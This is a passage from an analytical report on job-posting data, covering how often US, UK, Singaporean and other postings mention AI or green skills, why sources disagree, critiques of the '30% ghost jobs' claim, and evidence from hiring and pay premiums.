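More recent figures from Australia also show mentions of AI agents growing fastest. In September 2026, mentions of agentic AI on SEEK were up 199% on a year earlier, compared with 160% for AI ethics and governance and 31% for generative AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*. Mentions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rose 274% in one quarter.

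### The fall of 2022 and the recovery

AI postings have not grown steadily in Indeed's US data. In the table below, the February 2020 share and most of the last column are calculated from other Indeed figures. The remaining shares and the index of all postings come from Indeed Hiring Lab.

| Date | AI share | All postings (February 2020 = 100) | AI postings (February 2020 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
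| February 2020 | 1.9% | 100 | 100 |
| Peak, early 2022 | 3.3% | About 160 | About 280 |
| December 2025 | 4.2% | 106 | 234 |
| April 2026 | 5.4% | 102 | About 290 |
| June 2026 | 5.9% | 101 | About 310 |

AI postings almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022. Most of the growth came from data and computing jobs that asked for skills such as machine learning. Employers then cut back on those jobs, and AI postings fell until their index was back in line with the index for all postings. That means the AI share had returned to roughly its February 2020 level of 1.9%.

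The AI share of postings began to rise again in mid-2023, as employers started asking for generative AI skills. At the end of 2025 the share was well above its 2022 peak, but the number of AI postings was still below its own peak because there were far fewer postings overall. The number probably didn't pass that peak until the first half of 2026.

The 2022 drop largely reflected a slump in technology hiring. Until early 2024, technology postings that mentioned AI rose and fell with technology postings in general. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported in August 2024 that computing listings had fallen substantially since before the pandemic, while listings in sales, food preparation and healthcare had risen. This shift does not explain the whole drop, at least in the UK, where Bone and colleagues held the mix of occupations fixed and still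 found a drop, though a smaller one.

During the recovery, by contrast, AI postings in technology grew while other technology postings shrank. By the end of 2025, technology postings that mentioned AI were 45% above their February 2020 level, while technology postings overall were 34% below theirs. The AI share of technology postings had therefore more than doubled (1.45 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 2.2).

The slump also lowers the UK growth figure. Bone and colleagues found that the AI share rose 21% between 2018 and 2023, an average of about 4% a year. Because 2023 came just after the fall, that average understates how fast demand was growing in better years. Bone and colleagues report that growth accelerated afterwards.

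### Why Indeed's share is higher than the AI Index's

Indeed's latest US figure, 5.9% in June 2026, is more than twice the AI Index's 2.6%. Much of the difference is due to timing, because the AI Index figure covers all of 2025, whereas Indeed reports a seven-day average and its share has been rising quickly. Indeed's share was 4.2% at the end of December, 4.9% at the end of February (Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026)) and 5.4% at the end of April.

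Timing accounts for roughly 2.3 points of the 3.3-point gap between Indeed's 5.9% in June and the AI Index's 2.6%. This estimate assumes that Indeed's share grew at a constant percentage rate from 1.9% in mid-2023 to 4.2% in December 2025, which gives an average of about 3.6% over 2025. The remaining point comes from differences in what the two sources count.

Different keywords could explain the whole one-point gap between Indeed's 3.6% and the AI Index's 2.6%. Indeed counts any posting that contains an AI term, even just "AI", while the AI Index counts only postings with at least one skill on Lightcast's list, according to Our World in Data. In Indeed's study of AI mentions, about 15% concerned recruiting tools or load matching, and roughly a quarter had no clear theme. Removing the first group lowers Indeed's share to 3.1%, and removing both lowers it to 2.2%, which is below the AI Index's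 figure. However, Lightcast's software may also tag some of these mentions as skills, in which case differences between the sources of postings must explain more of the gap.

Lightcast collects postings from many sites, while Indeed is a single site. Lightcast's annual figure also counts new postings over the year, whereas Indeed appears to count those open on a given day. If AI jobs stayed open for eight weeks and other jobs for six, AI's share of open postings would be about a third higher than its share of new ones. Neither company publishes the figures needed to separate these effects from the effect of keywords.

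The gap is even wider in Singapore. The AI Index puts the AI share of postings there at 4.7% in 2025. Tech Observer's *AI job ads in India hit record share, Indeed data show* reports that Singapore's share was above India's when AI mentions in Indeed's Indian postings reached a record 11.7%. Timing alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A law can also increase mentions of AI. Wilson (2026) reports in *Ontario* that the share of Ontario postings that mention AI has tripled. Since January 2026, the province has required employers with at least 25 staff to disclose in public job postings whether they use AI to screen applicants. These notices raise a keyword count even if demand for AI skills hasn't grown, and they may account for much of Ontario's rise.

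### Beyond technology jobs

In Singapore, 60% of the 2025 postings that mentioned AI skills were for jobs outside technology. The largest numbers of these were in finance and accounting, architecture and construction, and maintenance and facilities. The results come from a government study by the Skills and Workforce Development Agency, which covered more than 300,000 postings a year and is summarized in AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026). An Israeli analysis put the share at 63%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *63% of roles requiring AI understanding are not in tech at all*.

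Most jobs are outside technology, so even a low rate of AI mentions there produces many AI postings. These percentages therefore don't show that a larger share of jobs outside technology mention AI. In Singapore, 4% of all the postings mentioned AI. If technology jobs made up a hypothetical 10% of postings, 16% of technology postings would mention AI, compared with 2.7% of other postings.

The agency also found AI skills in postings for three in five of the roughly 1,600 job roles it examined, mostly skills in using applications and tools. Liu and Webber cite a finding that employers sought some AI skills in nearly a quarter of US occupations in 2024, whereas in 2015 demand was highly concentrated in computing and mathematical occupations. Both figures measure how widely AI skills have spread across jobs, but not how often employers ask for them in each job.

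Singapore's AI share grew slowly from 3.6% in 2022 to 4% in 2025, then reached 5.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Up to 2025, the growth was in middle and senior roles, where the share rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. In junior roles it stayed at about 3.4%.

The share of Indeed's US job postings that mention AI varies by occupation. In December 2025, AI terms appeared in 45% of data and analytics postings, 15% of marketing postings (up from 8.4% at the start of the year), 9% of human resources postings (up from 4.4%) and 6% of accounting postings. By April 2026, more than 47% of software development postings mentioned AI, a higher share than any occupational group had in December.

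### Jobs that AI could do

Counts of AI postings cannot show whether AI is reducing demand for other workers, such as copywriters. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) addresses this question using Lightcast postings.

They began with a measure from Anthropic that gives each task a higher score if AI could do most of it, if people already use AI for it, and if they mostly hand the task over instead of working on it with the AI. Averaging the tasks by the time workers spend on them gives each occupation a score from 0 to 1. The economists counted occupations that scored at least 0.2 as highly exposed and compared their postings with those in other occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release. In simplified form, the effect in quarter t is

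[ln H(t) − ln H(0)] − [ln L(t) − ln L(0)],

where H is postings in highly exposed occupations, L is postings in the others, and quarter 0 is the third quarter of 2022. For example, if H fell from 100 to 80 and L from 100 to 90, the result would be −0.118, a relative decline of about 11%.

Postings in occupations highly exposed to AI declined relative to others, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release. It did not clearly speed up afterwards, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. Within exposed occupations, junior and senior postings moved broadly in parallel. The economists conclude that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but was not its main cause.

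The early start is strong evidence that something other than ChatGPT began the decline, but weaker evidence about later years. Without AI, demand for exposed occupations might have recovered after 2023. If so, AI had an effect even if the gap stayed the same.

Liu and Webber tested whether firms that ask for AI skills go on to post fewer jobs. They used Lightcast data on about a million firms from September 2023 to November 2025, and measured a firm's AI adoption as the share of its postings in which it asked for AI or machine-learning experience. A firm whose AI share was one percentage point higher had about 0.08% more postings a month later, but the difference had vanished after a year. Liu and Webber treat this as essentially no effect and do not claim that AI caused the small increase.

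Their measure misses many firms that use AI. In 2025, 5.5% of firms had an AI posting, but 10% of businesses in a Census Bureau survey said they had used AI. A firm that replaced its copywriters with ChatGPT might never advertise for an AI skill and so count as a non-adopter. The study also measured each firm's total postings, which would not change if the firm hired engineers instead of clerks, the kind of shift Acemoglu and colleagues found.

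AI can also create demand for workers who need no AI skills. Indeed Hiring Lab reported in mid-2026 that postings linked to building data centres were surging, including those for installation and maintenance workers with electrical knowledge. Dynamic Business reported that advertisements for data-centre jobs on SEEK rose 78.7% in the year to October. A contractor's posting for electricians to wire a data centre might not mention AI, and so would not count towards the AI share. In the New York Fed's comparison, it would presumably count among the less exposed occupations, and extra postings in that group make demand for the exposed occupations look weaker.

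## What do postings show about demand for green skills?

The low-carbon share of US jobs barely changed during the 2010s, according to the postings that Saussay and colleagues analysed. The employment-weighted share rose from 0.83% in 2010 to 0.97% in 2012, fell to about 0.80%, and rose again from 2015. The share of jobs in fossil fuels fell steadily over the decade.

The skill mix of low-carbon work changed more than the total. In low-skilled occupations, the share rose from 0.50% in 2010 to 0.61% in 2019, with growth in construction and installation. In high-skilled occupations, it fell from 0.39% to 0.26%. These percentages seem to be each group's contribution to the national share, because the national share is higher than either. If so, the proportion of low-carbon jobs in low-skilled occupations rose from about 56% to 70%.

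Over the decade, the low-carbon share of postings fell from 5.5% to 3.9% for engineers and from 3.0% to 1.6% for business specialists. The number of low-carbon postings could still have risen. For example, if total engineering postings doubled, the number of low-carbon ones would have risen by 42%.

### Solar and wind

Curtis and Marinescu found that US solar and wind postings both more than tripled between 2010 and 2019. Solar postings grew especially fast and rose before newly installed solar capacity did. That order makes sense if companies recruit people to sell, design and build solar projects before the panels start producing power.

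Saussay and colleagues contrast this growth with their own nearly flat series, but the two results are closer than they look because Curtis and Marinescu report the number of postings, and online postings of every kind were growing quickly. Brookings estimates that all US postings grew 11% a year over 15 years. At that rate, the total would have grown about 2.6-fold between 2010 and 2019, so a tripling of solar and wind postings would have raised their share by only about 17%.

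### The 2009 recovery act

The rise in the low-carbon share between 2010 and 2012 coincided with green investment under the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the 2009 stimulus law. Saussay and colleagues cite earlier research that found this green spending affected construction workers most. The growth of low-carbon work in low-skilled occupations fits that finding.

The timing is weak evidence that the Act caused the rise. The series starts in 2010, after the Act passed, so it has no baseline from before the Act. The country was also coming out of a recession, which could have changed the kinds of jobs employers advertised. And the share rose again from 2015 without a new stimulus law, so other factors can raise it by similar amounts.

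Comparing firms that experienced an event with firms that did not gives better evidence about causes. Arenas-Arroyo, Fabian and colleagues (2025), in *Demand for Green Skills in an Evolving Landscape*, made this comparison for hurricanes, using US postings from 2010 to 2019, the storms' paths and a new measure of postings that require green skills. After a hurricane, firms in the affected areas were 6.4% more likely to post such jobs. For example, if 5% of firms would otherwise have posted one, about 5.3% would do so after a hurricane. The effect was strongest among firms that serve local markets.

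Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues interpret hurricanes as a signal of the risks of ignoring environmental problems. Rebuilding could also explain the result, since local contractors repairing damaged houses may need people who can fit insulation or solar panels. Either way, the study shows that demand for green skills can rise without a change in climate policy.

### Faster growth in the UK

The green share of UK job postings grew by 67% between 2018 and 2023, or about 11% a year, in the Lightcast data that Bone and colleagues studied. In one place they describe this as growth in the number of postings, but their chart shows a share. Unlike the AI share, the green share did not drop in 2022.

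Demand for renewable energy skills grew fivefold over those five years, and demand for nuclear power and safety skills tripled. Demand for waste removal skills also grew sharply. Some of these increases may have started from a low base, because a skill needed only 100 postings in 2018 to qualify for the list of fastest-growing skills.

The difference from the United States could come from the definition, the country or the period:

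- **Definition.** Bone and colleagues count nuclear power and waste removal as green, while Saussay and colleagues exclude both. Two of the UK's fastest-growing areas would therefore add nothing to the US series. The UK figures also have no employment weights, so they depend more on which occupations advertise online.
- **Country.** Bone and colleagues suggest that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led governments to promote solar and wind power to replace Russian gas. The United States, where shale gas production expanded greatly in the 2010s, had less reason to hurry.
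- **Period.** The two series overlap only in 2018 and 2019. A US surge after 2019 would not appear in Saussay and colleagues' data.

The difference between the US and UK results is probably due in good part to the years they cover. *Green Job Postings in London* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the green share of postings rose sharply in every UK region during 2022 and 2023, after the US series had ended. LinkedIn data on hires suggest that the increase was not limited to the UK, since the green share of hires rose in all 47 countries covered between 2021 and 2025 (Sustainability Magazine, 2026). In both the United States and the UK, green hiring grew much faster than the share of workers with green skills. A direct test of the period's effect would apply one list of skills to both countries' postings for the same years.

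### London up to March 2026

London has one of the few series on green job postings that run into 2026. Dwan-O'Reilly, an economist at the Greater London Authority, used Lightcast data to estimate that green jobs made up 4.2% of the city's postings in 2019, 6.1% in the year to March 2025 and 6.5% in the year to March 2026. Total postings are back to roughly their pre-pandemic level, so the number of green postings must also have risen by about half since 2019.

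Growth has slowed since 2023. The number of green postings in London has been broadly stable, and their share of all postings kept rising partly because other postings fell. Recruitment of sustainability specialists has declined steadily, while demand for many skilled trades has grown.

A posting counts as green under Dwan-O'Reilly's rule if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. It asks for at least one of more than 600 green skills.
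2. It has one of more than 440 green job titles.
3. It belongs to one of more than 50 occupations that the energy transition depends on, such as electricians, plumbers and carpenters.

The third condition counts an advertisement for an electrician to rewire offices, even if it mentions nothing green. Dwan-O'Reilly argues that advertisements for tradespeople are often too short to list skills, so a search for green terms would miss many jobs that involve installing heat pumps or solar panels. The condition therefore overcounts green jobs instead of undercounting them. It affects the measured level of demand more than the trend, because most of the growth came from postings that ask for green skills.

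The earlier rule, which counted only postings with a green skill, gave a much lower level. The Greater London Authority's *Online postings for green jobs in London* used this rule and found 54,400 such postings in 2022, or 2.7% of the total. Green job titles were rarer, appearing in only 0.5% of postings even in the North West of England, where they were most common.

London has the lowest green share of any UK region, at 6.2% in Dwan-O'Reilly's regional comparison (6.5% is given elsewhere for the same 12 months). Scotland has the highest of the shares he reports, at 9.0%, and specialises in renewable energy and storage. South West England stands out for biodiversity and heat pumps, and the South East for electric vehicles. London has more than 40% of the UK's sustainable finance postings, and their share of all London postings is 2.7 times the national share.

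### Europe, Australia and Canada

Colombo, De Santo and Trentini (2025) found in *Let's get green* that about 5% of job advertisements in 26 European countries between 2019 and 2023 were green (1.4 million of 29.2 million). They used data from Eurostat's Web Intelligence Hub and counted an advertisement as green if it listed at least one green skill. Their list combines the green skills in ESCO, the European taxonomy, with terms that Cedefop identified.

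The sample includes only advertisements that state pay and several other details, about 10% of the full dataset. Colombo and colleagues argue that this does little harm because they mostly compare jobs within the same occupation. That is reasonable for their comparisons, but the 5% figure would still be wrong if green employers state pay more or less often than others. Bone and colleagues' UK data suggest the error may be small, since 37% of green postings stated pay, compared with 39% of all postings. The 5% figure is also an average over five years, so it cannot show growth.

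The OECD's *Vocational education and training (VET), green and STEM jobs* (2026) uses Lightcast postings from Australia, Canada and the UK to study vocational qualifications and the overlap between green work and science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Green occupations made up about a quarter of postings in Canada and more than a fifth in Australia and the UK, according to Devdiscourse's *Green and STEM Jobs Surge as OECD Calls for Urgent Skills* (2026). Nearly half of the UK's newly emerging green occupations were also STEM occupations. Nearly a third of apprenticeship postings, apparently in Canada, were for green occupations, which is modestly higher than their share of about a quarter of all postings there.

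These high shares seem to come from counting every posting in a green occupation as green. They are close to the 20% of US employment that the same all-or-nothing approach classes as green, a figure that greatly overstates how many people do green work. Devdiscourse describes green jobs as spreading across industries, but it gives shares without earlier figures for comparison.

| Place and period | What counts as green | Share of postings | Source |
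|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2010–2019 | At least one of 389 low-carbon skills | 0.9%, weighted by employment | Saussay and colleagues |
| London, 2022 | At least one green skill | 2.7% | Greater London Authority |
| 26 European countries, 2019–2023 | At least one green skill from a different list | 5% | Colombo and colleagues |
| London, year to March 2026 | Green skill, title or occupation | 6.5% | Dwan-O'Reilly |
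| Scotland, year to March 2026 | Green skill, title or occupation | 9.0% | Dwan-O'Reilly |
| UK and Australia, published 2026 | Green occupation | More than 20% | Devdiscourse |
| Canada, published 2026 | Green occupation | About 25% | Devdiscourse |

Most of the shares in the table cannot be compared with one another. The UK's share ranges from under 10% in every region to more than 20% nationally, depending on the rule for what counts as green. The only like-for-like comparisons are between London and Scotland, and among the three countries in the OECD paper.

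### What green jobs ask for

Low-carbon postings in the United States ask for more skills, and a wider variety of them, than other postings, partly because low-carbon work is common in demanding occupations such as engineering. Saussay and colleagues split the gap into a part due to this mix of occupations and a part that remains within occupations. Suppose 30% of ordinary postings ask for a management skill, compared with 45% of ordinary engineering postings and 50% of low-carbon engineering postings. Of the 20-percentage-point gap between low-carbon engineering postings and ordinary postings, 15 points are due to the occupation and five to the difference between low-carbon and ordinary engineering postings.

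In the real data, differences within occupations accounted for up to a third of the gap for management, social and technical skills. Studies that compare whole occupations miss this part and understate how much retraining people would need. But the gap is probably inflated, because postings that list many skills are more likely to count as low-carbon. Saussay and colleagues leave the identifying skill out of the comparison, but this does not remove the bias.

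European advertisements show a similar pattern, with green ones placing more emphasis on social, communication and management skills. Green advertisements were most concentrated among managers, professionals, technicians, craft workers and machine operators, and were less common in clerical work, sales and elementary jobs. Within the same occupation, industry, country and year, green advertisements asked for slightly more education and slightly less experience. The education gap was only about a twentieth of a level on the study's scale, but it was statistically significant because the sample included 29 million advertisements.

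In the UK, 23% of green postings asked for a formal qualification, compared with 12% of postings that were neither green nor AI-related. This can be consistent with the growth of low-carbon work in low-skilled US occupations, because the UK figure is based on what employers wrote in advertisements, which over-represent professional jobs, while the US figures are weighted by employment. London's most requested green skills also include knowledge of environmental, social and governance standards, which is used in office work that a low-carbon list would probably leave out.

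The green skills employers want also depend on the industry. Butt and colleagues found that the green skills carmakers in Mexico asked for were mostly in efficient logistics and environmental monitoring. In an analysis that relied on forecasts, demand grew fastest for skills in renewable energy, recycling and hydrogen. The postings covered only July 2024 to July 2025, which is too short a period to separate a trend from seasonal hiring.

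### The Inflation Reduction Act and the US retreat

All three US posting studies above end in 2019, so they cannot show what happened after the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy, or after Congress withdrew much of that support in 2025. The 2022 law could support a stronger test than the 2009 stimulus because it gave extra incentives for renewable energy in designated "energy communities". Researchers can compare postings there with postings elsewhere, before and after the law.

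Employment figures do cover the start of the retreat. The United States had 3.52 million clean energy jobs at the end of 2025, nearly 37,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to an analysis of federal data by the environmental business group E2. The fall of about 1% ended four years of growth, Spector (2026) reports in *US clean energy jobs fell in 2025 for the first time*. In mid-2025, Congress removed renewable energy tax credits that were due to last roughly another decade.

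Willis (*Trump policies prompt 37,000 lost clean energy jobs in US*, 2026) attributes the loss to government policy, but the rest of the energy industry also shrank. Total energy employment fell by about 86,000 (Hoplamazian, *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year*, 2026) to 8.4 million (U.S. Department of Energy, *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report*, 2026). Clean energy had about 42% of the jobs and 43% of the losses, so it shrank at almost the same rate as the whole industry.

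Policy may still have had an effect. Clean energy might have kept growing if the tax credits had stayed, and solar accounted for most of the jobs lost in electricity generation. The figures also cover only about six months after the credits were withdrawn, and companies may have been finishing projects they had started earlier. Clean energy installations remained at record levels.

A fall in employment also does not show that demand for the workers' skills fell. The Department of Energy reports acute shortages of workers with electrical skills, partly because of data-centre construction. If a solar company cut ten electrician jobs and a data-centre contractor advertised for ten electricians, a count based on solar skills would show falling demand. Under London's rule, the contractor's advertisement would count as green.

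## Do more postings mean more hiring and stronger demand?

On Indeed, US postings that mention AI have roughly tripled since February 2020, and London's green postings have risen by about half since 2019. Neither figure measures hiring. If the growth reflects real demand, employers should be hiring more of these workers, or at least offering higher pay to attract them.

### Postings without hires, and hires without postings

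An advertisement can run for months without anyone getting the job. The employer may have lost its budget, found no suitable applicant or forgotten to take the advertisement down. Some employers never meant to hire from the advertisement. Workshift describes firms that post jobs to collect résumés, and others that have already chosen the candidate. Gallego (2026), a US senator who wrote to federal agencies about the practice, adds that some employers post jobs to satisfy compliance rules or to make investors think they are growing.

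Permanently open advertisements are harder to classify. A hotel that always needs cleaners may leave one advertisement up all year. It might lead to no hires in a quiet month and ten in a busy one, but the count of postings stays at one.

People also get jobs that no employer advertised, for example through a friend's referral. Employers can also obtain AI or green skills without hiring anyone, by using outside contractors or training existing staff, and Bone and colleagues note that postings miss both. If one bank teaches 50 analysts to use machine learning and another advertises for two engineers, only the second bank's demand appears in the count of AI postings.

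These gaps have little effect on growth rates if they stay the same size. Suppose 10% of postings lead to no hire and each of the others leads to one. If the share that leads to no hire rises to 20%, postings have to grow by 12.5% just to produce the same number of hires (0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125). Workshift reports no known analysis of how often advertisements lead to hires, so it is hard to say whether the share has changed.

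### Hiring by employers with no vacancies

Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013), in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, used JOLTS records from 2001 to 2006 to compare each establishment's vacancies at the end of one month with its hires in the next. Establishments with no vacancies at the end of the month had 45% of all employees and made 42% of the next month's hires, so they hired at close to the average rate.

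Timing explains much of this, although Workshift takes it as a sign that hiring depends heavily on channels other than job postings. If the electrical contractor advertises a job on 3 April and fills it on 20 April, JOLTS records a hire in April but no vacancy at the end of March or April. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that more than one in six hires happened without any vacancy as JOLTS defines it. Vacancies that opened and closed within the month therefore probably account for more than half of the 42%. A dataset that counts every new posting during April would include the contractor's advertisement, but a count of postings open on the last day would not.

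Davis and colleagues also found that fast-growing employers fill their vacancies much faster. Establishments with stable employment filled 1% to 2% of their vacancies a day, compared with more than 10% at those that grew by at least 7% in a month. With ten vacancies, a stable employer would hire someone every five to ten days, while a fast-growing one would hire at least one person a day. Employers can speed up hiring without adding vacancies by raising pay, lowering their standards or advertising more heavily. Posting counts may therefore understate how much faster a fast-growing AI start-up is hiring than an established firm.

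### Are 30% of US job openings fake?

A popular claim is that about 30% of US job openings are "ghost jobs", which lead to no hire. It comes from *The Ghost Job Economy* (Escalera, 2025), an analysis for MyPerfectResume, a company that sells résumé-writing tools. Escalera subtracted the 5.2 million hires in JOLTS for June 2025 from the 7.4 million openings and concluded that 2.2 million jobs, or 30% of the openings, "never materialized". Gallego has asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to explain the same 30% gap.

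Subtracting June's hires from the openings at the end of June does not show how many openings are fake, because hires are a flow, counted over the month, and openings are a stock, counted on one day. Suppose that 100 jobs open every month and employers fill each one after exactly two months. At the end of any month, 200 jobs are open and employers have made 100 hires that month. The subtraction would class half of the openings as fake, even though employers fill all of them.

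In a steady market where employers fill every job,

"ghost job rate" = 1 − (hires ÷ openings) = 1 − (1 ÷ D),

where D is the average number of months that a job stays open. The rate is 50% if jobs stay open for two months, zero if they stay open for one month and −100% if they stay open for half a month. In such a market it measures only how long employers take to fill jobs.

Escalera's figures give construction a ghost job rate of −44%, because firms had 242,000 openings and made 348,000 hires. No industry can have a negative number of fake jobs, yet Escalera treats construction as a healthy exception. The table sets the 2025 figures beside those from Davis and colleagues. The overall rate is 28%, not 30%, because the industry figures add up to slightly different totals.

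| US sector | Hires per opening, 2001–2006 | Hires per opening, June 2025 | "Ghost job rate", June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outside farming | 1.3 | 0.72 | 28% |
| Construction | 3.1 | 1.44 | −44% |
| Leisure and hospitality | 1.8 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Information | 0.8 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Health and education | 0.7 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Government | 0.8 | 0.40 | 60% |

For 2001 to 2006, the same formula gives a ghost job rate of −30% across all openings, which is impossible. The sectors with the highest ghost job rates in 2025 already had the fewest hires per opening two decades earlier.

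Hires per opening have fallen since then, but JOLTS data alone cannot show why. In 2025 there were about 140 openings for every 100 hires a month. If genuine jobs stay open for 1.4 months, none of those openings are fake. If they stay open for one month, 40 of the 140 are fake, or 29%. If they stay open for three-quarters of a month, 65 are fake, or 46%. The 30% claim therefore depends on assuming that every genuine job takes one month to fill.

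Employers may also be recruiting less actively than they used to. Mui (2022), in *A Vacant Metric*, points out that JOLTS treats a short Facebook post about a job the same as hiring a recruiter and sending interviewers to job fairs. Cheaper advertising lets employers keep openings that they are in no hurry to fill, which are real but weaker signs of demand.

JOLTS does not count online listings, so even a correct formula could not establish Escalera's claim that one in three of them leads to no hire.

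### Better estimates of unfilled postings

JobMentis' *Ghost jobs* (2026) cites two estimates that about a fifth of postings are ghost jobs. Greenhouse, a recruitment software company, reported in 2025 that employers never fill 18% to 22% of the postings in a quarter. Hunter Ng analysed 270,000 interview reviews on Glassdoor and estimated that as many as 21% of postings were ghost jobs.

The two figures are close, but they measure different things. Greenhouse's data presumably cover only its own customers, and interview reviews come from applicants, who may not know whether the employer hired someone else. A fifth is a plausible rough estimate of the share of postings that lead to no hire. The share posted in bad faith is probably lower, because an employer may search in earnest and find nobody.

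Other widely quoted figures are weaker. Fortune (2026) reports a 2024 survey in which 40% of employers said that in a year they had advertised at least one job they did not intend to fill. This doesn't show what share of postings were fake. If every employer posted 20 jobs a year and 40% of employers included one fake job each, only 2% of postings would be fake.

Clarify Capital, a lender to small businesses, looked at 176,268 Indeed advertisements in February 2026. Its study, *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market*, counts any advertisement that had been up for at least 30 days as a potential ghost job. But the median vacancy at the UK's JobCentre Plus lasted about five and a half weeks, so more than half of those vacancies would have counted as potential ghost jobs.

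None of these sources gives a separate figure for AI or green jobs. JobMentis reports that Ng found the highest rates in specialised sectors and at employers with 1,001 to 5,000 staff, which is weak evidence that AI postings could be worse than average.

### Do posting counts predict who finds work?

In *Labor Force Transition Dynamics*, Shen and Zhu (2023) tested whether posting counts predict moves between unemployment and work. They combined about 237 million US postings from Lightcast, dated 2010 to 2019, with 1.6 million records from the Current Population Survey. Each record shows whether a person aged 25 to 54 was employed or unemployed in two consecutive months. Almost a quarter of the unemployed had found work a month later, and fewer than 1% of the employed had become unemployed.

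For each combination of state, occupation and industry, Shen and Zhu measured posting activity in a given month as

p ÷ (1 − p),

where p is the estimated probability that a posting of that kind comes from that month and not from a random day in the decade. If the group's daily postings that month equal its average for the decade, p is 0.5 and the measure is 1. If they are twice the average, p is two-thirds and the measure is 2. A statistical model estimates p from all the postings together, which gives usable values even for combinations with very few postings.

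When postings were higher, more unemployed people found work and fewer employed people lost it. This held even when Shen and Zhu compared months within the same year, so the long recovery of the 2010s does not fully explain it. Posting counts predicted these moves into and out of work about as well as the unemployment rate did, and each contained information that the other lacked. Counts broken down by state, occupation and industry did best, outperforming the unemployment rate, which is encouraging for analysts who use postings to study particular kinds of work.

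However, the counts mainly helped to explain layoffs and the return of laid-off people to work, and added little for people who quit or were entering the labour market. The test also leaves out most hiring, since fewer than 20% of hires are of unemployed people, according to Mui. If a machine-learning engineer moved straight from one company to another, the data would show no change.

Shen and Zhu studied the whole labour market, and there is still no direct test of how often AI or green postings lead to hires. The closest evidence for AI is a 2026 study by Jensen and Schneider, cited by Castaneda and colleagues. It links vacancies to records of employers and their staff, and finds that firms asking for a larger share of digital skills later grow in total employment. But digital skills include much more than AI, and the extra employees could be in any job. LinkedIn's figures show hires for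 green work rising in many countries, but do not link them to particular postings. The comparison of NLx postings with job changes tested the mix of occupations and did not separately test the AI or green jobs within them.

### Pay as a second check

If employers want more workers than they can find, they should raise pay. Suppose the number of workers that employers want at current pay grows by d%, and the number of people willing to do the work at that pay grows by s%. Then pay changes by roughly

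(d − s)% ÷ (E + W),

where E is the percentage by which employers cut the number they want when pay rises by 1%, and W is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises. If demand grows by 20%, supply stays the same and E + W is 2, pay rises by 10%. If supply also grows by 15%, pay rises by only 2.5%. The result is again 2.5% if supply stays the same but workers can retrain so easily that E + W is 8.

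Rising pay is good evidence of rising demand, but demand can also rise while pay stays flat. If electricians can learn to install solar panels in a few weeks, employers may be able to hire many more installers without paying them much more. High pay is weaker evidence than rising pay, because difficult work can pay well even when plenty of people can do it.

Much of the raw pay gap between AI or green postings and others comes from differences in the types of job and employer. The table shows how much the gap shrinks when the comparison is between more similar jobs and employers.

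| Postings | What the comparison holds constant | Extra advertised pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, UK | Nothing | About 75% | Bone and colleagues |
| AI, UK | Year, education, experience, region, industry and broad occupation | 23% | Bone and colleagues |
| Green, UK | Nothing | Up to about a third | Bone and colleagues |
| Green, UK | Year, education, experience, region, industry and broad occupation | 3% | Bone and colleagues |
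| Low-carbon, US | Year, occupation, local area and number of skills | 6.5% | Saussay and colleagues |
| Low-carbon, US | The same, plus the employer | 3.7% | Saussay and colleagues |

### Pay for AI skills

The 23% estimate comes from the equation

ln(pay) = a + b × AI + controls,

where AI is 1 for an AI posting and 0 for any other, and the controls are those in the table. Bone and colleagues found that b was 0.23 and described this as 23%. The exact conversion is e^0.23 − 1, or about 26%. On the same scale, postings that required a PhD offered 33% more than those with no education requirement, and postings that required a master's degree offered 13% more.

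Even the 23% probably overstates what AI skills add to pay in otherwise similar jobs. The equation uses only nine occupational groups, so it compares AI engineers with teachers and other professionals. It also does not control for the employer. Castaneda and colleagues cite another UK study, by Garcia-Lazaro and co-workers, that put the premium at about 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills.

UK evidence is mixed on whether growing demand raised the AI pay premium. Advertised pay for AI jobs dipped between early 2022 and mid-2023, when demand for them fell. The premium was also higher in occupations where more postings asked for AI skills. But it was no higher in occupations where the share of postings asking for AI skills had grown most over the previous two years. The occupations with the most AI postings may simply have the most specialised AI jobs.

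US data fit a shortage better. Castaneda and colleagues found that the AI premium fluctuated between roughly 15% and 20% before ChatGPT's release and had risen to almost 30% by the end of 2025. Over the same period, the share of postings that listed AI skills rose from 1–1.5% to nearly 3.5%. One would expect both to rise if demand for AI skills grew faster than supply.

These estimates control for industry, education, experience and state, but apparently not for occupation, so a change in the mix of AI jobs could explain part of the increase. The premium grew most at small and medium-sized firms. Castaneda and colleagues suggest this may be partly because AI jobs differ more from the usual jobs at small firms than from those at large firms.

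### Fewer degree requirements

Employers who cannot find enough workers may relax their requirements instead of raising pay. In the UK, the share of AI postings that asked for a formal qualification fell from 36% in 2018 to about 31% in 2023. Qualifications made little difference to pay within AI postings. Bone and colleagues found a slight premium for master's degrees and none for PhDs, while postings that asked for a bachelor's degree offered less than those with no stated requirement. When they controlled for experience, a weak premium for higher degrees reappeared. In green postings, higher degrees brought more pay, but the differences between levels were smaller than in other jobs.

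Bone and colleagues interpret the AI results as a shift towards hiring for skills. Another possible explanation is that AI jobs have spread from research teams to departments such as marketing, where employers are less likely to require a degree. Some employers may also leave out the requirement because nearly all their applicants have degrees. AI postings still asked for qualifications far more often than other postings.

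### Benefits other than pay

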